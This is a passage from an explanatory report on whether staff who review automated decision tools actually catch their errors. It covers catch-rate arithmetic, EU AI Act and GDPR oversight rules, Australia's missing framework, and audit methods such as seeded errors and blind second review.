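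The organisation can then remove the tool in stages, starting with clients who have few assets and ending with the energy companies. It should decide beforehand how many errors would make it pause the removal. It also needs to keep its most knowledgeable people until the end and agree with the supplier in advance on the price of emergency help.

In a summary of its AI standard, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) tells government agencies to phase systems out in a controlled way, assess the risks and provide transition plans if necessary. DTA's *Statement 41* requires them to keep compliance records and to securely decommission or repurpose the computers, which includes wiping servers. Before wiping the servers, agencies should check whether staff still need the old system's worked examples, because AccComp's accountants relearned much of their job from the examples in theirs.

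An organisation that loses a tool overnight has no time for a manual run or a staged removal, but it can do the inventory and the rehearsal while the tool is still working. If AccComp had asked its accountants in 2014 to redo one client's old tax report by hand, it would probably have found the problem while it still had both FAMSyst and the key user.

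## Checking that human oversight works

Like AccComp, any institution that asks staff to review a tool's recommendations can fail to notice when reviewers stop exercising judgement. Overall accuracy and the number of overrides, which the institution probably already tracks, can still look good.

### A small fall in accuracy that hides a large loss

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that recommends approving or refusing each application, and staff make the final decision. The tool is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. In the first year, staff override 60 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong, so their catch rate (the share of the tool's errors they correct) is 50%. The other 20 overrides replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions. In total, 60 final decisions are wrong, 40 because staff missed the tool's error and 20 because they overrode a correct recommendation, so the final accuracy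 is 94%.

A year later, the tool is no better, but staff override only 20 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. They now catch 12.5% of the tool's errors. They miss 70 errors and introduce 10 new ones by overriding correct recommendations, so accuracy is 92%.

The new figure, 92%, is exactly what the office would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. Staff used to remove a quarter of the wrong decisions and now remove none. A manager could easily dismiss the two-point fall as chance, because with 1,000 cases a year, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about four points to a very slight rise.

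For yes-or-no decisions, if the tool makes *E* errors, staff make *O* overrides, and *C* of those overrides catch an error, the number of wrong final decisions is

(*E* − *C*) + (*O* − *C*) = *E* + *O* − 2*C*

Staff therefore improve on the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right. (If there are more than two possible answers, they can also replace one wrong answer with another.)

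The override rate fell from 6% to 2%, which in this case was a bad sign. The table also shows two other ways the second year could have gone.

| | Tool's errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 94% |
| Second year | 80 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% | 92% |
| Second year, with a better tool | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% | 98.5% |
| Second year, with poor overrides | 80 | 60 | 5 | 6.3% | 87% |

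With a better tool, the override rate also falls to 2%, even though staff are checking better than before. When staff override the tool poorly, the rate stays at 6% and they do more harm than good. A manager who set a target for overrides would risk producing the outcome in the last row.

The same ambiguity arose in Polish job centres, which once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of the software's results. It is hard to believe that the software was right that often, but the override rate can't prove it was wrong.

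To calculate a catch rate, the office has to know which recommendations were wrong, including those that staff accepted. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, suggests checking a sample of past decisions, such as 10%. In the benefits office, a 10% sample of accepted recommendations would contain about four errors in the first year and seven in the second. The office couldn't tell that difference from chance, so it would need a much larger sample or a different method.

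### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes many uses of AI in credit scoring, hiring, education, public administration and medicine as high-risk. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

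Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old credit model for years without complying. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

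A duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the same regulation later weakened it. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union gave the burden on smaller firms as its reason for the change. An employer could meet either version without finding out whether its staff catch errors. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had completed an AI course.

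The benefits office could meet the oversight duties equally well in both years of the example. Its staff would have the same training, authority and stop button, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies another gap: the supplier must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the employer controls the workload, training and working conditions that partly determine it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may treat this duty as a requirement to display a notice. They also doubt that a regulator could often prove automation bias, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

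*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two main ways regulators could test oversight. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. An auditor running an experiment would have staff oversee the system for a set period and count how often they notice its errors and correctly override them. Checklists are cheap but can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments need specialists, and the results may not apply in another workplace or after an update.

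Langer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors start with a checklist and run an experiment if the result is unclear. But an office that catches 12.5% of errors might clearly pass the checklist, and then nobody would run the experiment. It would be safer to test the offices where a missed error could do the most harm.

### Data-protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* explains that an organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents.

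An organisation can avoid these limits by having a person make the decision, but European guidelines say that person's involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, says reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software doesn't have. For example, software might treat a blank address as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority published its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

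In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time a score was too low.

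The ruling makes it harder for organisations to escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of an automated process, but the court didn't say how to measure how strongly that person draws on a score. Staff in the benefits office followed the tool in 94% of cases in the first year, when they caught half of its errors, and in 98% in the second, when they caught hardly any. People who check carefully will also agree with a good tool most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether staff are checking. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight, and that organisations should continuously assess its effectiveness.

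### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper published by the Attorney-General's Department in November 2024, made the need clear. It counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised such decisions, with very uneven safeguards. The consultation drew more than 40 submissions, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*.

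By late 2026, there was still no framework. In July, the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. In September, the Attorney-General's spokesperson said the department was still consulting, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September to create a mandatory framework for automated decision-making. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to assess risks and explain decisions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support it. The government's own disability insurance bill would instead let computers make "evaluative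 determinations", which include exercising discretion.

Outsiders often can't tell where automated decisions are happening, let alone whether anyone checks them. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with the legal power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. The government has committed to "considering" a body to oversee automated systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Royal Commission wanted such a body to monitor technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use for clients. That list doesn't include whether staff notice the system's mistakes, so a new body could do everything on it and still miss the problem in the benefits office.

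### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong recommendation placed among real ones, under safe conditions, to test whether staff notice it. Because the tester already knows the right answer, using seeded errors avoids the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

The benefits office could take 40 closed applications, have senior staff agree on the correct decisions, and change the names and dates. It would attach a wrong recommendation to each and add the cases to the normal queue over several months. The software would have to block any resulting payment or letter, then tell the reviewer that the case was a test and whether they had caught the error.

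If staff catch 20 of the 40, the standard error of the catch rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079

and 1.96 times this is about 15 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 35% and 65%. This is precise enough to reveal a fall to 12.5%, when staff would catch about five, but not a fall to 40%. Halving the uncertainty would take 160 cases. If ten people share the 40 cases, each gets only four, so the office can judge the department but shouldn't use the results to rank individuals.

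At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 40 seeded errors would take ten hours of staff time. Preparing them would probably take longer, because they have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. If they are too obvious, the catch rate will look better than it is. The best source is errors that appeals or earlier audits have exposed, although these leave out any kind of error nobody has noticed yet.

Airports have long done something similar. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then notifies screeners that the images were tests. Radiologists have also had test cases in their normal work, but to measure how many cancers they missed rather than how well they checked an AI system. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months.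 Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

People therefore search better when there is more to find, so a test session full of errors will overstate the share of errors that staff catch on a normal day. Seeding can have the same effect if it is too frequent. In the benefits office, adding 40 seeds to 1,000 real cases would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 8% to about 11.5%, which is probably tolerable. If the tool made only five errors in 1,000 cases, the same 40 seeds would make errors almost nine times as common.

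The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regularly planting errors to test whether reviewers notice them, but only where this doesn't affect anyone's case or impair reviewers' work. It hopes the practice will also keep staff attentive, though it cites no evidence that it does. A hospital can use old scans under invented names, but should never show a false recommendation for a patient who is waiting for treatment. Allegheny County's software fault shows why this matters, because it put real families at risk of wrong decisions while giving researchers a rare test of whether screeners notice wrong scores.

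### Regular sessions without the tool

Deliberately adding errors to a tool's output tests how staff work with the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also recommends periodically testing staff without the tool, which measures their unaided performance and gives them some practice.

British breast screening shows that regular testing is practical. Under the PERFORMS scheme, which began long before hospitals had modern AI tools, people who read mammograms for the national screening programme regularly assess sets of cases with known outcomes and find out how they compare with their colleagues. If hospitals keep AI out of these tests as they introduce it elsewhere, they will have a record of unaided performance from before and after its introduction. The scheme doesn't show that an occasional test is enough to prevent deskilling, and we don't yet know how much practice people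 need.

Switching the tool off for real patients is riskier. In the pooled trials of colonoscopy, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points. If a department did 2,000 colonoscopies a year and turned AI off for 100 of them, it would miss adenomas in about eight patients whom AI would have helped. Many of these adenomas would be tiny, so the harm might be small, but the patients would gain little. 100 procedures are also far too few to detect a moderate loss of skill.

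Recorded cases avoid this risk. When a decision can wait, having staff make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it, because the patient or client still benefits from both judgements. These checks mostly take staff time. In a benefits office, two half-days a year would be enough for each reviewer to decide roughly 20 closed applications without recommendations and go through the mistakes.

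### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with serious consequences, such as those in disciplinary proceedings. The AI Act will require two people to verify a match separately in one high-risk area, remote biometric identification, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

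Two reviewers who each catch half of the tool's errors will together catch 75% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 50% if the second follows the first. Real pairs probably fall in between, because a case that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. Hiding the first reviewer's answers from the second prevents copying, but both may still miss the same difficult cases.

A second review of every case could nearly double the cost of reviewing, so most offices would use it only for a random sample. The sample has to include recommendations that staff accepted, and refusals as well as approvals. In unemployment insurance, investigators in American states already re-examine random samples of paid and denied claims. They can see the original decision, so their review isn't blind, but they can find people the state wrongly refused.

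A disagreement doesn't show who is right. The EDPS recommends recording how often reviewers disagree and setting a formal way to break ties. The institution also needs to apply the same standards over time, or it may mistake a stricter panel for a decline in its staff's performance. The two reviews of the advice from Penda's tool, for example, probably applied different standards.

If a second reviewer finds that a real decision was wrong, the institution must be ready to correct it. This makes second review more useful to clients than seeding errors, which can only reveal invented mistakes.

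### Feedback on outcomes and time per case

Reviewers can learn from their overrides only if they find out what happened afterwards. For example, a radiologist can be told that a patient with a supposedly clear mammogram later had cancer, or a loan officer that a borrower defaulted. But these results may take years, and some never arrive, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Feedback can also change behaviour in unwanted ways, as may have happened when the Chinese lender began to judge officers partly on defaults.

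EDPS suggests using appeals as another source of feedback. This takes few resources and helps the people who appeal, but staff learn little about the people who don't. Staff also learn little about wrongful approvals, because someone who receives money by mistake is unlikely to complain. An office that relied on appeals alone might gradually teach its staff to approve more applications.

Human oversight doesn't work if reviewers don't have time to read the files. Suppose a reviewer has a quota of 60 cases in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes each, but reading an application properly takes 15 minutes. The reviewer can't check most recommendations, whatever their training or legal authority. An auditor can quickly detect this by comparing the quota, and the time each file was open, with the time an experienced colleague needs. Fixing the problem would cost more than detecting it, since allowing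 15 minutes a case would require about twice as many reviewers.

Some evidence supports allowing more time. Pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, and the Chinese loan officers did slightly worse during the busiest hours. But neither finding shows how many minutes are enough, and people can spend 15 minutes on a file without questioning the recommendation. Measuring time per case therefore helps identify impossible workloads but doesn't prove that anyone is checking the recommendations.

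The EDPS also proposes maximum workloads for each shift, breaks after demanding decisions and rotation between tasks to prevent habituation. These ideas are sensible, but the checklist gives no evidence that they raise the catch rate. Rotation could lower it if people move on before they know the work well enough to recognise an error. An institution could test such a change by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and seeding the same errors in all of them. With 40 seeded errors in each half, the catch rates would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so smaller offices would have to pool their results.
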